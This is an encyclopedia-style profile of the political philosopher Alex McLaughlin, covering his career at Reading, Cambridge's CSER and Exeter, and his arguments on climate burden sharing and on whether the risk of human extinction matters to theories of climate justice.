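# Alex McLaughlin: career and work on climate justice and existential risk

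## Education, academic posts and the years at CSER

Alex McLaughlin is a political philosopher who writes about the ethics of climate change. He studied at the universities of Southampton and Reading, spent three years as a research fellow at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and has been Lecturer in Global Political Theory at the University of Exeter since 2023. In his early work, he examined who should pay for dealing with climate change. At Cambridge he began to study whether the possibility of human extinction should matter to theories of justice, a question that philosophers of climate change had mostly neglected. His current project is about how far protesters may go when governments fail to act.

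McLaughlin works on climate justice. Activists use the term more broadly, but in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice* (2024), published in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, he reserves it for the debate in analytic political philosophy about the moral questions that climate change and the response to it raise. Much of that debate concerns burden sharing, or how to divide the costs of mitigation and adaptation among states or people. Mitigation means preventing warming, chiefly by cutting emissions. Adaptation means protecting people from the warming that happens anyway, for instance by building flood defences.

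### Southampton and Reading

McLaughlin took his first degree, in Modern History and Politics, at Southampton. He stayed another year for an MSc in Global Politics, when he specialised in political philosophy, according to his interview for CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2020). In 2015 he won a scholarship to the Leverhulme Trust Doctoral Programme in Climate Justice at Reading.

The programme was new. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, had given Reading £1 million for it the year before (*University awarded £1m for new climate justice PhD Programme*, 2014). The money was to train 15 doctoral students, with the first five starting in October 2015, so McLaughlin was almost certainly in the first intake. Catriona McKinnon, then Professor of Political Theory at Reading, led the programme. She argued that climate change is a physical phenomenon that creates social problems,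 and that only ethically informed policy will solve them. The university said too few academics and advisers understood both the science and the justice side of the subject, so it drew supervisors from seven departments, including meteorology, agriculture, law, philosophy and politics. It expected projects on topics as varied as the communication of climate science and the idea of climate change as an international crime.

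McLaughlin's own project was at the philosophical end of this range. McKinnon and Rob Jubb supervised his thesis, *Climate Change Burden Sharing: Capacity, Responsibility, and the Distinctive Wrong of Noncompliance* (April 2019). It argues that, with exceptions, ability to pay should determine who bears the burdens of preventing intolerable climate change. According to the acknowledgments, Stephen Gardiner, one of the best-known philosophers of climate change, discussed the project with him at length while a visiting professor at Reading. McLaughlin also thanks Simon Caney and Henry Shue, from outside the university, whose positions recur throughout his later articles.

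A complaint in the introduction to McLaughlin's thesis explains much of what he did next. He says that some established views about climate justice are out of date and that recent contributors have not noticed. He borrows the point from Shue, who had warned that moral theorists make themselves irrelevant by repeating old formulations of a problem after the situation has changed. In this case, the states with the largest duties to cut emissions had known about the problem for decades and had mostly not done their part, which a theory that assumed the cuts were about to begin would miss.

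Philosophers have a name for work that starts from such failures. Nonideal theory, in McLaughlin's usage, is political theory that does not assume everyone complies with their duties, whereas ideal theory works out what each agent owes on the supposition that all the others will pay their share. Suppose ten states each owe a cut of ten units, and four of them do nothing. Ideal theory covers the original ten units apiece. What the other six states owe now, and what anyone may do about the four, are questions for nonideal theory. (Philosophers draw the distinction in several other ways as well, and McLaughlin acknowledges this before settling on his own.)

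In the same year as his thesis, he published "Justifying subsistence emissions, past and present" in *The British Journal of Politics and International Relations*. Subsistence emissions are those that people cannot avoid when meeting their basic needs. The University of Reading's list of his work includes only the thesis and this article. After the doctorate, he stayed at Reading for a year as Teaching Fellow in Political Theory.

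### The fellowship at Cambridge

In September 2020 McLaughlin began a three-year British Academy Postdoctoral Fellowship at CSER. It was one of 36 that the Academy, the United Kingdom's national body for the humanities and social sciences, announced on 2 September (British Academy, 2020). The scheme gives early-career researchers experience of university research and teaching, with the main emphasis on finishing one significant piece of publishable work.

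The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded CSER in 2012. According to the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, they believed that threats to the whole human species need far more scientific study than they get. The aims stated in CSER's *Our Mission* (2017) mostly concern the dangers of new technology, but also include the global effects of human activity, and so climate change. The centre looks for risks that are global in scale and plausible but poorly understood. Its research covers environmental risks, risks from artificial intelligence and duties to future generations, and the University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* lists political philosophy among the fields the centre relies on.

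People in this field do not all mean the same thing by "existential risk". McLaughlin uses it for the risk of an event or process that threatens the extinction of the human species, whether by itself or in combination with others. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of destroying a large share of humanity, probably without causing extinction. A pandemic that killed a third of the world's people, for example, would be a global catastrophe that the species would survive.

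Both definitions are deliberately thin, describing what might happen but leaving open why it would be bad. Many researchers on existential risk include the reason in their definitions because they hold some form of longtermism, the view that making the far future go well is a key moral priority of our time (on the strong version, the key priority). Longtermists worry about extinction because it would prevent all the good lives that future people might have led. On this view, a permanent halt in technological progress could count as an existential risk even if nobody died of it, since humanity would never reach its potential. McLaughlin finds this account unattractive. He also has a practical reason to use the thin definition, because he wants to ask whether extinction matters to climate justice and needs a definition that doesn't already assume an answer.

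McLaughlin accepts that "existential risk" can also properly describe a threat to a single community or state, such as the one indigenous cultures faced under settler colonialism, and he is more reluctant to set this usage aside. Many indigenous groups have already lived through the mass death and cultural devastation that others fear for the whole species. People tend to overlook this, which is part of the reason he has reservations about the term, even though it was in the title of his fellowship.

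The British Academy's *Postdoctoral Fellowship Awards 2020* summarises McLaughlin's plan for the project, titled "Climate Change, Global Development and Existential Risk". It begins from the carbon budget, the limited quantity of greenhouse gas that the world can still emit while keeping warming within a safe limit. Widespread noncompliance with emissions cuts has made this budget scarce. A very poor state might want to pursue development policies that would push the world outside the safe budget. Doing so would significantly raise the chance of the most dangerous climate outcomes, but holding back would leave its people poor. Most of us think that humanity must reduce its exposure to existential risk and that states have a right to development, but in a case like this we cannot fully honour both.

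McLaughlin calls such cases tragic. They are worse than ordinary hard choices because others caused the scarcity. In the CSER interview, he blames high-emitting states, whose inaction has put an enormous strain on the budget and so threatened the prospects of poorer parts of the world. If those states had cut their emissions in time, the poor state might have been able to develop safely. Telling it to stop would therefore make it bear the burden of a wrong that others committed, while letting it carry on would expose everyone, including the poor, to greater danger. The project aimed to work out the rights and duties of the different agents in this position, and then to use the results to recommend policies that would ease the conflict.

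The argument depends heavily on the claim that development in very poor states would *significantly* raise the likelihood of the worst outcomes, but the summary includes no figures for this. If these states' emissions turned out to be small beside those of the rich states, the conflict would mostly disappear, and the right response would be to let the poor states develop and press the large emitters harder. The case would still show something about who had created the shortage, but it would be a case about fairness, of the kind McLaughlin had already treated in his thesis, and would have little to do with existential risk.

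CSER came to describe a similar problem in its own account of how global injustice drives catastrophic risk. Its examples include states that rely on subsistence emissions to meet basic energy needs, and it calls the resulting dilemmas "difficult and unnecessary". The word "unnecessary" fits McLaughlin's view well, since richer states could remove much of the dilemma, for example by paying for clean energy.

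The interview dates from 21 October 2020, a few weeks into the fellowship, and is the fullest statement of his motives. He told CSER that he had become increasingly pessimistic about holding warming to 1.5°C or even 2°C, targets proposed at different times in the United Nations climate negotiations. He said there might be reason to worry about existential risk even if the world met these targets, but he thought it would probably miss them, which made the worry much more serious. In that case, he was concerned that the burdens of getting out of the situation should not fall on people living in poverty. He has not grown more hopeful since. In the 2024 article, McLaughlin cites the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf's judgement that 1.5°C is probably out of reach without substantial geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate).

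He also liked the prospect of working at an interdisciplinary centre with an ambitious agenda, and he hoped its profile would bring his research a wider audience. His reason for working on climate change was partly philosophical. He argued that climate change seems to show that we have strong obligations to people far away from us in both space and time, which challenges the popular view that our moral obligations come mainly from our relationships with people close to us or from the institutions we share with fellow citizens. Asked about the main challenges facing humanity, he put climate change first, but he added that a few weeks at CSER had made him more aware of the others. He suspected that there were many more potential existential risks than people think, because political systems interact with natural and technological ones in complicated ways.

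In 2020, McLaughlin opened his British Academy summary by stating without qualification that scenarios associated with climate change pose an existential risk to humanity, and he was asking how to weigh that risk against development. By 2024 he was writing that he did not assume climate change was likely to cause extinction, only that it was reasonable to be concerned about it. The two statements are compatible, since an unlikely outcome can still be a risk, but he was now asking whether the concept of existential risk was useful at all in theories of climate justice.

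During the fellowship, McLaughlin was also a College Research Associate at St John's College, Cambridge. The college's profile of him, *Dr Alex McLaughlin*, mentions an interest in the ethics of political resistance, so he was already interested in the subject of his present research before he left.

### Exeter

He joined Exeter in 2023, at the end of the three years. CSER's page *Alex McLaughlin* now lists him as a Research Affiliate and former Research Associate, and the centre mentioned its "alum" when it announced *The Monist*'s special issue on existential risk. His article in that issue came out of both posts. The British Academy fellowship supported the research, the article lists Exeter as his address, and he had presented versions of it at Cambridge, Exeter and the University of Washington. His former supervisor is also at Exeter, where SRM360's page *Catriona McKinnon* lists her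 as Professor of Political Theory.

Online profiles of McLaughlin disagree about where he works. His profile at the Centre for Science and Policy, a Cambridge policy network, is titled *Dr Alex McLaughlin* and still lists him as a Research Associate at CSER. So does his author profile at The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. St John's still lists him as holding the fellowship. These three profiles are undated but reflect the years from 2020 to 2023, and the first two repeat almost word for word the biography that CSER published with the October 2020 interview. Exeter's profile is also undated, but it must be later because it records the 2023 move. Neither Exeter nor CSER lists any further change of title or post for 2026.

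On his Exeter profile, *Dr Alex McLaughlin*, he divides his research into three overlapping strands. His current work concerns permissible protest and resistance in response to climate change, including forms of dissent that go beyond the norms of civil disobedience. The strand on existential risk is, he writes, at an earlier stage. Activists regularly voice fears of extinction and catastrophe, but political theorists seldom discuss them, and he wants to find out whether the theorists are right to neglect them. So after three years at CSER, he still treats the importance of its central concept as an open question. The oldest strand grew directly out of his doctoral thesis and concerns how states ought to share the costs of mitigation and adaptation, and whether that question can be settled without first having a general theory of global distributive justice.

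## Who should bear the costs of climate change

Most of McLaughlin's writing on burden sharing concerns the emissions sink, the limited capacity of the Earth's atmosphere, oceans and forests to absorb greenhouse gas safely. Philosophers usually treat this capacity as a single shared resource. Cutting emissions means giving up some use of the sink, and adaptation is necessary because people have already used so much of it. Who should bear these costs therefore depends largely on how much of the sink each state or person may use. McLaughlin defended one view of these shares in his thesis and a different one in an article five years later.

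### Equal shares or a total package

The popular answer is emissions egalitarianism, the view that access to the sink should follow its own principle of equal shares. The simplest version divides the total that humanity can safely emit over time equally among people, and charges the cost of adaptation to those who have exceeded their share. The political theorist Steve Vanderheiden wrote in 2011 that most scholars in the field defended some form of this view, though they seldom argued for it at length. Nobody has a prior claim to the atmosphere, so when Peter Singer asked why anyone should get more of it than anyone else, equal shares seemed the obvious answer. McLaughlin suspects that the view also appeals because the countries that have burned the most fossil fuel are mostly rich, so equal shares of emissions would tend to reduce other inequalities too.

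Simon Caney and Chris Armstrong are also egalitarians, but they think it is a mistake to seek equality in emissions themselves. McLaughlin sets out their position, integrationism, in *Global egalitarianism and climate change* (2024). Integrationists think emission shares should follow from a general theory of distributive justice. They care about how well people's lives go overall, which emissions affect along with many other goods. Caney objects that if justice concerns each person's share of a total package of goods, it makes no sense to ask for a fair share of one good in the package.

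Suppose Paul lives in a cold country and likes long drives, while Suzie lives in a mild one and likes long walks. Equal emissions would leave them with very different levels of welfare, so equalizing their welfare would mean allowing Paul more emissions. People also want energy rather than emissions themselves, and those with access to solar or wind power can get it without using the Earth's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. Armstrong says of natural resources in general that they are "tremendously important, but nothing special".

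Both men allow exceptions. Votes, for instance, should be equal whatever else people have, because an unequal vote undermines a person's standing as a citizen. Caney thinks emission permits have no such symbolic importance. He would work out people's entitlements to emit in five steps: settle a complete theory of global and intergenerational justice, check that its demands on nature are sustainable, calculate how much energy each person is entitled to under it, determine how much of that energy could come from non-fossil sources, and leave the remaining choices to a political process.

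In the thesis, McLaughlin accepts Caney's arguments against equal shares but rejects the method Caney builds on them. Caney presents his five steps as neutral between theories of justice, but the first step requires a complete theory of justice before any consideration of the politics of climate change. Some philosophers, including Andrea Sangiovanni, think the content of justice depends partly on the practices it governs. They could accept all of Caney's arguments against equal shares and still be unable to take his first step.

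McLaughlin doesn't hold this view. His egalitarianism is close to Caney's, so he needs a further argument, which he keeps in his later work. He argues that even if distributive justice concerns total packages, it need not be the only thing that determines who should pay for climate change, and that how states have treated one another might also matter.

He took the criticism beyond climate change in "Integrationism, practice-dependence and global justice" (2023). According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he recommends rejecting the concept of integrationism and presents a dilemma, one side of which is that the concept is trivial. A passage in the thesis suggests how it could be trivial. If integrationism means only that we should think about climate change in light of other questions of global justice, hardly anyone would disagree.

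### The Exemption

In the thesis abstract, McLaughlin gives the dominant role in burden sharing to two principles about capacity, meaning how much an agent can afford to contribute. Under the first, which he calls the Exemption, nobody whose capacity falls below a threshold should bear any costs of climate policy or climate impacts. He does not specify the threshold, which could be a poverty line or a higher standard of sufficiency.

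Many very poor people have no affordable energy except fossil fuels, so protecting them from costs will often mean letting them emit. Philosophers had usually defended this with Henry Shue's 1993 distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions. On this view, emissions from expensive beef in a London restaurant should be cut before those from the electricity for a village waterworks.

McLaughlin admires the distinction but thinks others have relied on it too heavily. One reason is that a right to emit addresses only one kind of cost. A very poor state might have to build a settlement for people fleeing climate damage in a neighboring state, simply because it is nearby. That would be plainly unfair, and a right to emit would not relieve it of that burden.

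He also finds a gap in Shue's reasoning, which he pursues in his 2019 article on subsistence emissions, written for a journal issue about Shue's paper. Shue objects that it would be unfair to make the poor give up necessities *so that* the rich can keep their luxuries. This objection works while the carbon budget has room for either the necessities or the luxuries. But the rich may have used so much of the budget that they would have to give up their luxuries whatever the poor did. The sacrifice of the poor would then no longer preserve anyone's luxuries, and the objection would no longer apply. Shue's distinction also doesn't settle what the poor may do when the rich should have made room for them and didn't, which is the situation we are in.

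The Exemption covers this situation, but if the poor may emit and the rich do not stop, total emissions may exceed a safe level. "The limit of climate justice: unfair sacrifice and aggregate harm" (2023), which shares its title with a chapter of the thesis, addresses this conflict. McLaughlin uses "the limit" to mean whatever principle protects the very badly off from the costs of mitigation. He writes in the abstract on PhilPeople that most scholars of climate justice accept some such principle, but that noncompliance by developed states has put it increasingly in tension with successful mitigation. Stephen Gardiner had already raised a similar worry about Darrel Moellendorf's "antipoverty principle", which he thought might justify temperature targets dramatically weaker than those that governments were discussing.

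McLaughlin tests the Exemption on a choice between two policies. One keeps warming low but imposes a small cost on some very poor people. The other does little about warming and costs the very poor nothing. He admits that many of us would choose the first, which the Exemption rules out. He replies first that the second policy is hardly possible in practice, because unchecked warming would hurt the poor most, and the Exemption protects them from that as well. Second, the choice leaves out the option in which the rich pay, which they could easily afford. To illustrate this, he cites Dale Jamieson's estimate that with serious mitigation the world would reach in 2050 the GDP it would otherwise have reached in 2049. McLaughlin thinks it would be inappropriate to weaken a protection for the poor because of a case that obscures how easily the rich could pay.

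The first reply is a good one. The second explains whose fault the dilemma is, but a poor country's government deciding whether to build a coal plant cannot make the rich behave better. If the rich refuse to do so for long enough, every available policy will hurt some very poor people, either through warming or through the cost of preventing it, and the Exemption alone is not enough to choose between them. McLaughlin concedes this, calling the case very tragic and saying that his principle would need a supplement. Moellendorf would pick whichever policy sets back the fight against poverty least. McLaughlin took no view in the thesis, but he later made the problem the centre of his research plan at Cambridge.

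### Ability to pay and the wrong of noncompliance

If the poor are exempt, others must cover the cost. Under the Ability to Pay Principle, McLaughlin's other principle about capacity, those above the threshold contribute more the richer they are. A common complaint is that this ignores history, since two equally rich countries would owe the same even if one had emitted ten times as much as the other. McLaughlin takes the complaint seriously, and he criticises Moellendorf and David Miller for dismissing most or all of the case for historical responsibility too quickly. He thinks that ability to pay is itself the best available measure of historical responsibility.

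McLaughlin's argument starts from the claim that past emissions were wrong because some states overused the carbon sink, taking more than their fair share. He doesn't base his argument on the harm each emission does, because equal quantities need not do equal harm. Carbon dioxide may stay in the air or spend a long time in the ocean, and the eventual damage depends on who is exposed and how well protected they are.

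But to know whether a state overused the sink, we need to know its fair share. For an egalitarian who cares about total packages, that depends on what else it and every other state had, and how easily it could have got energy from another source. Nobody can reconstruct all this for 1890 or 1950, so McLaughlin calls historical fair shares "unrecoverable". We can still say roughly who exceeded them. A state that was already rich had a weaker claim on the sink, and its claim was weaker still because it could more easily have paid for alternatives to fossil fuels. Richer states are therefore more likely to have exceeded their shares, so wealth can serve as a proxy for overuse. Since ability to pay is also a plausible principle in its own right, McLaughlin makes it the baseline.

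Today's wealth is only a rough guide to past wealth, so McLaughlin allows departures from the baseline and calls these departures parameters of responsibility. A state that has grown rich only recently, such as China, may pay less than its present means suggest, while one that was rich until a recent recession should pay more. No state may claim a reduction unless others have made up the difference, since otherwise the total effort would fall short. He intends the parameters as standards for judging states' pledges under the Paris Agreement, and they do not yield exact sums.

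He also considers Green Utopia, an imaginary country that became rich entirely on clean energy. It would owe as much as any other rich country, although it had overused nothing. McLaughlin sets the case aside because no such country exists. That is reasonable when the aim is to guide policy, but the case shows that his baseline measures wealth, and indicates overuse only as long as wealth and overuse are correlated.

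His final parameter is for noncompliance. States that kept increasing their emissions from a position of advantage after about 1990 should pay more than their means alone would require. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, published its first report in 1990, and McLaughlin adds a short grace period because governments cannot rebuild an energy system at once. By 2001 the panel had warned that the damage from climate extremes would fall disproportionately on the poor. Cuts would have been affordable, yet emissions per head in the United States did not fall back below their 1986 level until 2008.

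McLaughlin argues that noncompliance adds a second injustice to the overuse of the sink, because it expresses disrespect to people who are alive now. Rich states knew that warming would mainly hurt the descendants of the poor rather than their own, and carried on for the sake of luxuries. People in vulnerable countries share a continuing political community with those descendants, and can see how little their own standing counts with the rich. McLaughlin supports this with Samuel Scheffler's view that many of our projects have value for us only because we expect other people to carry on after we die. In the Maldives, where 80% of the land is less than a metre above sea level, people already have reason to doubt that their community will survive.

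The argument also gives McLaughlin a reply to John Broome and others who would cut emissions now but pass some of the cost to future generations, on the assumption that people will be richer then. A state that has disrespected its contemporaries can hardly make amends by having future generations pay.

Awkwardly, this makes the extra burden depend on who gets hurt. If a rich state's emissions had endangered its own descendants as much as everyone else's, it would have been just as reckless, but it would not have sent this message to the poor, so it would owe nothing extra on this ground. McLaughlin thinks such a state would still wrong future people, but he relies on the unequal pattern of harm to explain why noncompliance should change how people divide the costs now.

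### The return to equal shares

By 2024 McLaughlin had a different answer to the problem of history. He sets out the idea of overuse in three steps, which he calls the Fair Share View:

1. There is a limit to the total use of a resource.
2. Each agent has a fair share within that limit.
3. An agent that exceeds its share is liable for at least some of the costs of the overuse.

McLaughlin finds this reasoning in many arguments about climate change, including the claim that the early industrialisers owe the Global South an "emissions debt". The reasoning works only if we can fill in the second step. In an invented example, two equally populous states, A and B, share a safe budget of 100 units. A has used 70 and B has used none. With equal shares, each state was entitled to 50, so A has gone 20 over. Even if B gets all 30 remaining units, it will be 20 short. A therefore owes B something for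 those 20 units, and might make up for them by supplying B with clean energy.

An integrationist needs to know much more. If A was the richer state while it was emitting, and had rivers it could have used for power, the share that would have equalised advantage might have been only 30, so A overused the sink by 40. If A was the poorer state and had no other source of energy, its share might have been 75, which is 5 more than it used. Whether the 70 units amount to a large debt or none depends on facts that changed over time and that we mostly cannot recover.

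Caney's procedure makes the difficulty worse because it relies on global institutions that have never existed. People would choose how to meet their energy entitlements through these institutions, which would help determine what a fair share is. Caney has also defended the principle that polluters should pay, on grounds that presuppose fair shares. As far as McLaughlin knows, Caney has never explained how the two positions fit together.

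Much of this difficulty was already in McLaughlin's thesis, where he concluded that we should use ability to pay because we cannot recover historical fair shares. In 2024 he drew nearly the opposite lesson. Many people are convinced that the early industrialisers took too much. He argues that if integrationists cannot make sense of that conviction, this counts against their view, and that it counts in favour of equal shares that the principle can account for it. He calls this "functional support", a reason to accept a principle because of the job it does in assigning responsibility. Integrationists overlook it because they assume that only distributive justice can justify a principle specifically for emissions.

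McLaughlin has also become less sympathetic to a separate objection to equal shares. Megan Blomfield had pointed out that part of the sink, such as the rainforests, lies within particular countries, which may have special claims to it. He called this objection forceful in the thesis but sets it aside in the article, saying only that he doubts a claim to territory includes a right to benefit from the territory's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases.

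McLaughlin constructs a reply for integrationists, which he calls Complex Climate Shares, that gives up Caney's institutions and estimates fair shares directly. On this view, a state's fair share is whatever would equalise advantage, given the other forms of energy open to it, and the state is liable if it exceeds that share. He objects that estimating these shares would take an enormous amount of information. He also points out that before industry spread, many disadvantaged societies could not turn emissions into energy on a large scale. A bigger share of the sink would not have made them better off, so it is hard to say what an equalising share would have been.

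The second objection seems less serious than McLaughlin suggests. An unused share of a cumulative budget does not expire, so an integrationist could try to work out one share for the whole period instead of one for each decade. The problem of information remains, and the best reply to it comes from McLaughlin's own thesis. If wealth is a decent proxy for overuse, integrationists can identify the overusers, at least roughly. He does not discuss this reply in the article.

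The proxy partly succeeds. If A is now much richer than B, the proxy correctly assigns most of the costs to A, but it would assign A the same costs if A had used only 50 units and become just as rich. If the two states are now equally rich, it assigns A nothing extra, and B has no basis for objecting that A took 20 units that should have been B's. This may not matter much for dividing costs in practice, since wealth and past emissions mostly go together. Equal shares do better if we think that B has a complaint against A in particular.

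Integrationists might also give up fair shares and charge states for harm, in proportion to everything they have emitted. McLaughlin thinks this fits badly with their view, because they deny that all emissions are morally equivalent. This is the weakest part of his case. Integrationists deny this equivalence because a tonne of emissions is worth more to some users than to others, but each tonne could still add the same amount to the *expected* harm to everyone else. McLaughlin mentions the appeal to expected harm, which he associates with Broome, but replies only that integrationists would need to say more.

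McLaughlin's alternative to integrationism is what he calls applied principles of global justice. He argues that egalitarians should keep equality as a fundamental commitment but stop trying to derive emission shares directly from it. They should look for a principle for deciding who ought to bear the costs in the unjust world we have, without waiting for better institutions. The principle should generally reduce inequality, though egalitarians may disagree about how strongly to insist on this. Some other moral consideration must justify any departure from what equality alone would require. McLaughlin takes the idea of a derivative principle from Sangiovanni and G. A. Cohen. But he thinks Cohen's "rules of regulation", which are the best rules for a society to live by all things considered, presuppose more institutional capacity than international politics has.

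Emissions egalitarianism could meet these conditions. We can apply it without building new global institutions, and it would mostly burden rich states. Respect between nations, which requires them to take their shared history seriously, could justify departing from strict equality. Many countries in the South carry heavy financial debts, while the emissions debt that others owe them has no practical effect. McLaughlin would limit the principle where it burdened anyone below a sufficiency threshold, much as the Exemption does. If A had wasted the proceeds of its 70 units and were now destitute, it would not have to pay.

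McLaughlin does not claim to have fully defended equal shares. An egalitarian could accept his whole case against integrationism and still prefer another applied principle. Ability to pay is an obvious candidate because it also identifies who should pay and reduces inequality more directly, although it would not express B's complaint. Anyone who chooses equal shares must decide how far back to count emissions and whether they belong to the country that makes a good or the one that consumes it. If 30 of A's 70 units went into goods for B, counting by consumption would leave A with 40, well within its share. In the real world, he notes, counting by consumption makes the link between present wealth and past overuse especially stark.

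## Whether existential risk belongs in a theory of justice

Climate activists often talk about extinction. Greta Thunberg has told protesters that humanity faces an existential crisis. Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, has written that the survival of the species largely depends on revolutionary change within a decade. Philosophers of climate justice rarely mention extinction, though many of them are just as angry about climate change. In the *Monist* article, McLaughlin asks why they don't and whether they should.

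One exception is McLaughlin's former supervisor Catriona McKinnon, who has proposed a new international crime of "postericide". The New Institute's *What is hope to you?* describes this as conduct that puts the human race at risk of extinction.

### The longtermist answer

The simplest explanation for why philosophers of climate justice have ignored extinction is that the activists are wrong about the risk. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two of the best-known longtermist philosophers, both doubt that warming could cause human extinction. Ord finds it "difficult to see" how even 13°C of warming could do so directly, since people could still grow crops in some regions and survive without air conditioning in others. MacAskill thinks that rich countries could adapt to 7 to 10°C, and that temperate regions would suffer relatively little harm.

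McLaughlin thinks this is far too confident. Scientists have done little research on warming this extreme. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) calls the possibility of climate-driven collapse or extinction "a dangerously underexplored topic". McLaughlin also cites climate and environmental scientists who told the writer Émile Torres that they consider MacAskill's claims seriously misguided.

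He also objects that Ord is looking for the wrong kind of cause. Heat could be catastrophic without making the whole planet uninhabitable, because it could make a major war more likely, spread infectious disease, or strain so many social systems that they fail together. These things could happen at much lower temperatures than the ones Ord and MacAskill discuss, and evidence about where wheat would still grow can't rule them out.

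This second objection is stronger. A lack of research leaves us unsure whether the risk is higher or lower than Ord thinks, so it undermines his confidence without giving us much reason for alarm. The indirect routes do give us reason for alarm, but they also make the risk harder to estimate. To estimate the risk from war, for example, we need to know how much warming raises the chance of a war and how likely that war is to kill everyone. McLaughlin does not attempt an estimate, and his argument does not assume that extinction is likely.

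His last objection is about politics. MacAskill writes that "we are making great progress on climate change", and John Halstead, another longtermist researcher, treats it as a good example of how society can solve a problem when enough people care. Henry Shue calls the same record "shamefully and pathetically unambitious". Neither MacAskill nor Halstead denies that the world will badly overshoot its targets, so they seem to disagree with Shue more about how to judge the facts than about what the facts are. Ord also wants to avoid assigning blame or taking sides in a political contest, whereas philosophers of climate justice mostly argue about blame and redistribution.

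MacAskill acknowledges that warming will hit hardest those who did least to cause it. But a critic in Crooked Timber (*On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, 2022) complains that he mentions this colossal injustice in one passage and never develops it, because he is preoccupied with whether civilisation will collapse.

McLaughlin concludes that philosophers of climate justice would be unlikely to take their view of the risk from longtermists. He adds that the prominent longtermist statements are mostly recent, while these philosophers have long been silent about extinction. But they might have decided for themselves, from reading mainstream climate science, that extinction was too remote to discuss. McLaughlin's objections give them reasons to reconsider, but don't rule out this explanation for their silence.

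### The Just Target

McLaughlin's own explanation is that theories of climate justice rule out extinction from the start. Besides the costs of mitigation and adaptation, climate change has what he calls impact costs, the damage from warming itself. How much mitigation and adaptation is required depends on how much warming we may allow, a limit Simon Caney calls the Just Target. Until recently, most philosophers said little about this limit and adopted whatever governments had agreed.

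Theorists disagree about the target. Caney describes a demanding version, under which climate impacts must not worsen inequality within or between generations, and a more modest one, under which they must not deprive anyone, now or later, of basic goods such as food, education and healthcare. Darrel Moellendorf says that warming must not set back efforts to reduce global poverty. Stephen Gardiner finds this too narrow and would also prohibit severe harm to nonhuman nature, among other things.

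All of these targets are much stricter than "avoid extinction". Moellendorf's is generally considered the least demanding, and he thinks it rules out warming above 1.5°C. If 2°C is already unjust because it would prolong poverty, we don't need a separate argument against 8°C. So the question of extinction doesn't arise if we assume everyone complies. Philosophers sometimes mention "catastrophe", but McLaughlin finds that they use the word to convey urgency, without giving it a specific meaning or building an argument on it.

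The world has missed every version of the target, or inevitably will. How far we exceed the limit therefore matters, and that is a question for nonideal theory. McLaughlin would still keep existential risk out of the target. States would have a duty to cut emissions for the same reasons as before, such as poverty and inequality, and the risk of extinction would matter only to what follows when they fail to do so. He admits that his explanation for the philosophers' silence is hard to prove.

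The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't follow that existential risk would disappear if everyone complied. A carbon budget that gives a two-in-three chance of staying below some limit also gives a one-in-three chance of exceeding it, and perhaps a small chance of exceeding it by a lot. Even if every state does its part, somebody has to decide how much of that last chance is acceptable. A target could include a limit on the acceptable odds, but then existential risk might help to determine the target after all. McLaughlin told CSER in 2020 that there might be reason to worry even at 1.5°C or 2°C, but he doesn't discuss this in the article, where the problem arises only from noncompliance.

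### Does the threat of extinction make climate change a worse wrong?

We can already condemn the large emitters for doing enormous harm to people around the world and to later generations. What would the threat of extinction add? Andreas Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. Extinction seems to differ in that no one would outlive the dead, and philosophers disagree about why this matters.

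McLaughlin doubts that the longtermist appeal to the loss of so many good future lives will persuade many philosophers of climate justice, because few of them are utilitarians. Their theories start from fairness or a right to some minimum standard of living, rather than a general duty to make the far future go well. He therefore considers two other accounts.

The first is Johann Frick's. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) contrasts the longtermists' kind of reason with the idea that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He has in mind our capacities for language, rational thought and moral concern, and for art, music and science. Suppose many trillions of happy people could live either all at once, after which the species would die out, or one generation after another over a much longer period. If all we want is more happy lives, the two seem equally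 good. Frick thinks we have a reason to keep humanity going that is not a reason to make it more numerous. Each generation has this reason, though other reasons may outweigh it. Those who cause dangerous warming would commit a further wrong by threatening the shared project of sustaining humanity.

McLaughlin doubts that this adds much. Any climate scenario that could plausibly end in extinction would also involve terrible suffering, and our duty to prevent that suffering is much stronger than our reason to preserve humanity's final value. McLaughlin seems right about how strongly we should condemn the emitters, but final value could still affect which policies we choose. Suppose two policies would cause the same suffering, but one had a slightly higher chance of leaving no survivors. Frick's view would help us choose between them, but the duty to prevent suffering would not.

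McLaughlin also has doubts about treating humanity as a single thing with a single value. Much work on climate justice is about how some groups have dominated others, often in the name of a particular idea of human progress. If we say humanity is valuable for its rational thought and scientific knowledge, we may be presenting the ideals of the European Enlightenment as universal. He thinks it may be hard to say what is valuable about humanity as a whole without this kind of bias.

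In *'Humanity'*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns gives a different reason to think the problem is serious. She considers Frick's remark that we can cherish something without wanting more instances of it. This is true of the Great Sphinx, but people die, so humanity is more like a forest, which we can preserve only by planting new trees. If Frick means the value of individual humans, then by his own remark we could respect that value while having no more children, and the species would end. If he means something over and above the individuals, we need to know what it is.

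Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that leaves everyone alive but destroys their ability to reason. The species would survive, but many of us would say that humanity had not, so humanity can't simply be the species. We might instead define it by its abilities and achievements, in which case it could in principle continue without any humans. But then somebody has to choose which abilities count, and McLaughlin expects cultural bias to affect that choice.

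Frick's supporters might answer by counting the variety of human ways of life as part of what makes humanity valuable. The destruction of an indigenous culture would then be a loss of the same kind as extinction, though a smaller one. This would bring the view much closer to the concerns of climate justice, but it would also make extinction less distinctive.

Some philosophers reject impersonal reasons of Frick's kind, or give them a smaller role. Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the particular attachments and projects of its last few generations. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) takes a contractualist view, on which an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that extinction can be wrong only because of the pain, death or psychological trauma it would cause to people who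 exist, and not because it would prevent millions of births or end civilisation.

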